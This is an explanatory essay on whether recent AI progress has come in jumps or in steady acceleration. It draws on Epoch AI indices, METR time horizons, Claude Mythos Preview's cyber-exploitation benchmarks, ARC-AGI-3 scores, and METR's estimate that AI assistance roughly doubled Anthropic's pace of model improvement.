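OpenAI trained the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, with reinforcement learning and released them in September 2024. Training models to reason in this way is probably the best candidate for a new idea since the transformer that made AI improve suddenly.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Comparing two releases can show whether scores also jumped, rather than only rising faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, scored 130, and the full version of the reasoning model o1, released that December, scored 142.7. At 6 points a year, that 12.7-point gain would have taken 2.1 years. Only half a year had passed, so o1 was about 1.6 years ahead of the trend.

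That figure assumes the old trend still held in June 2024. If progress had already sped up to 14 points a year by then, the same step put o1 only five months ahead. Some evidence suggests it had. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast afterwards. If that date is right, reasoning models can't explain why the acceleration began. Epoch AI dates a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, of 40%, to October 2024. Neither date is exact, because few models set records in those years.

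In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three measures, but several curves that bend smoothly upwards did nearly as well on those measures. The data therefore don't show whether there was a jump followed by faster growth or one continuous acceleration.

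The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training models for such restricted conditions. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Perhaps reasoning models improved mainly at what developers trained them to do. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend is hard to detect.

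It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a new idea. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. The last two changes are increases in scale, though of a different kind from making a model bigger.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) checked whether these changes had produced a leap in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting one, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by that summer. Instead, the time horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He judged that progress was around 50% faster than before but had included no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed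 several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

### Time horizons from an hour to 27 hours

METR's staff introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

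| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best model of the time | 2 seconds |
| March 2025 | Best model of the time | About 1 hour |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Best model of the time | About 17 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The figures for 2019 and April 2026 come from Globaia, which adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

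The biggest step between two neighbouring models with precise figures was from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, equal to about five months of progress. Anthropic released them two and a half months apart, so Opus 4.6 was less than three months ahead of the trend. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which puts the model anywhere from two months behind the trend to about a year ahead.

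The interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When almost every task is easy for a model, the estimate of its time horizon depends on a few results. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It found that its estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Within weeks the larger set was nearly exhausted too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

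The figures of 17 hours for April 2026 and 27 hours for November 2026 come from different tests, so comparing them directly could be badly misleading. They imply a doubling every ten months, a dramatic slowdown from the doubling every three months or so that the table implies for March 2025 to April 2026. Kinniment and colleagues, however, find that growth is still fast. Switching to a harder test can also hide a jump, or create an apparent one if the test happens to suit the newest models.

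Human times are another source of error. In the new set they are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the tasks equally moves the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

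Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range before 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates progress up to then. If so, the later acceleration in ability was larger than it looks on the chart.

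In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, after the startling release of Opus 4.6 in February, she thought this was much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although she had made that forecast for the old tasks.

Progress also looks slower on the work that employees give to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data published by OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Faisal reports that this length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew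 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of work, since an employee's request may depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. The gap still weakens the case for a jump in general ability. On tasks where success is a matter of judgement, models have improved visibly but gradually. In METR's test of designing AI evaluations, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year before Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", and even Opus 5.5 did not produce a usable design.

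### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Most public tests measure exploitation, in which a model receives a known flaw and must use it to make a program do something forbidden. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and extended its straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

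All-or-nothing scoring probably didn't create this lead. ExploitGym, one of the tests with a big improvement, gives credit only if the model gains full control over what code the program runs. But scores also improved a lot on ExploitBench, which awards points for up to 16 partial achievements, and on simulated attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) scores by the number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

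Epoch AI gives two reasons why some commentators had seen no advantage for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. Testers had run some of the benchmarks on a version saved before training was complete, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored close to the maximum. The lead became clear only when people tested the finished model on harder tasks.

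The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it heavily, including with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

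Scale is the most likely cause of the leap in exploitation. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model was on trend given its greater size and the time since the previous release. He adds that being able to make models bigger again was itself effectively a break in the trend. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of size from that of better training, but no public evidence suggests that a single new idea caused the leap.

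### Whether ten years is a sensible threshold

Seven months is 0.6 years of progress, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 1.1 years. Both are far below the ten years of progress at which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate.

| Release | Ahead of the earlier trend | How much this could vary |
|---|---|---|
| o1, on the general index | 1.6 years | 5 months if the trend had already steepened |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on time horizon | 3 months | From 2 months behind to a year ahead |
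| Claude Mythos Preview, on exploiting flaws | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5, on exploiting flaws | 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

The ten-year threshold is far too high for AI. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach it only by going from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take about 140 million working years. AI could go from below human ability to above it in a single release and still fall far short of the threshold.

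Two other standards suit AI better. One is the normal variation between releases. If leading models are usually within two or three months of the trend, a lead of seven months is unusual, although this record contains too few releases to say how unusual. The other is how long people need to respond. Epoch AI thinks that if Mythos-level ability became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A company that needs a year to replace an old system, and expected to have that year, would have only five months if the ability arrived seven months early.

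By either standard, Mythos Preview was a real but modest jump in one field. A jump like this would barely show up in a general index, because exploiting software is only a small part of what the index measures.

### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent improvement has been on ARC-AGI-3, François Chollet's newest test of learning in unfamiliar situations. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

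This cannot be converted into years of progress because there are no earlier scores on the test. ARC Prize also designed the test around things that models did badly, which guaranteed that scores would start low.

A percentage can exaggerate how sudden such a rise is, because it is squeezed at both ends. Researchers often convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that a model's log-odds rose by the same amount every month, from a score of 1% in March to 79% in November. Its scores at two-month intervals would be:

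| March | May | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 79% |

The underlying improvement never changed pace, but someone who saw these scores would think that little happened until July and that a breakthrough came in late summer. The real scores may have followed a different path, but their start and end points are compatible with steady progress, so the rise by itself is not evidence of a jump.

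Scores on this test also depend on the software around a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70%, but 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model itself was the same, so a higher score does not always mean that a model has become more capable.

A rise from 1% to 79% in eight months is extremely fast, even if it was gradual. It counts against the view that current methods can't learn to handle unfamiliar environments, and as far as is publicly known, it didn't require replacing the language model.

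### A few large ideas or many small ones

If most progress in AI comes from a few large ideas, another such idea could cause a leap, whereas many small improvements would tend to produce a smooth trend. Researchers usually measure an idea by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach the same result.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimated from other research that the remaining innovations contributed a further gain of less than tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

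Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and found that the two have different scaling exponents. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more computation. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, mostly from the change from LSTMs to transformers. Many other innovations made little difference to the exponent.

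This supports both sides in the dispute over large ideas. There were many small improvements, as Hanson expected, but one architectural idea, the transformer, was worth more than all the others that Gundlach and colleagues examined, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yet the transformer caused no leap in general ability when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. It would be twice as efficient at first, 16 times as efficient after a thousandfold increase, and 128 times after a millionfold increase. Nobody could get the full benefit until companies had built much larger computers, so most of the gain would arrive gradually.

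Because those computers now exist, a company could get most of the benefit of a similar idea in its first big training run. The history of the transformer is therefore less reassuring about the next large idea than the smooth trend suggests. But researchers would find such an idea harder to recognise, since small experiments would show little of its benefit.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

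The strongest evidence of a recent change in pace comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute and the use of AI in research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment.

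Anthropic's public estimate uses AECI, its version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By October 2026, this had put Anthropic almost a year ahead of its old trend. It gained that lead over several releases, so this was an acceleration rather than a single discontinuity.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index also gives a figure of about 1.4. The record was 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart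 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Twenty points in a year is 1.4 times the earlier rate of 14, though this is a crude check because it uses only two models.

Observers also disagree about whether the pace changed or Mythos only caused a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone can be read as a step at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep also fits well. There may have been both a jump and a change of pace, but the graph has too few models and too much error to show how much each contributed.

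METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment also mentioned hiring as a major factor.

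If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, triple their earlier contribution. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

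Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

Making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour if compute for experiments is no higher than it would otherwise have been. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. She compares this to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

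The result depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain would need only about 4.8 times the labour. The staff's reports agree with Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI's help to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.
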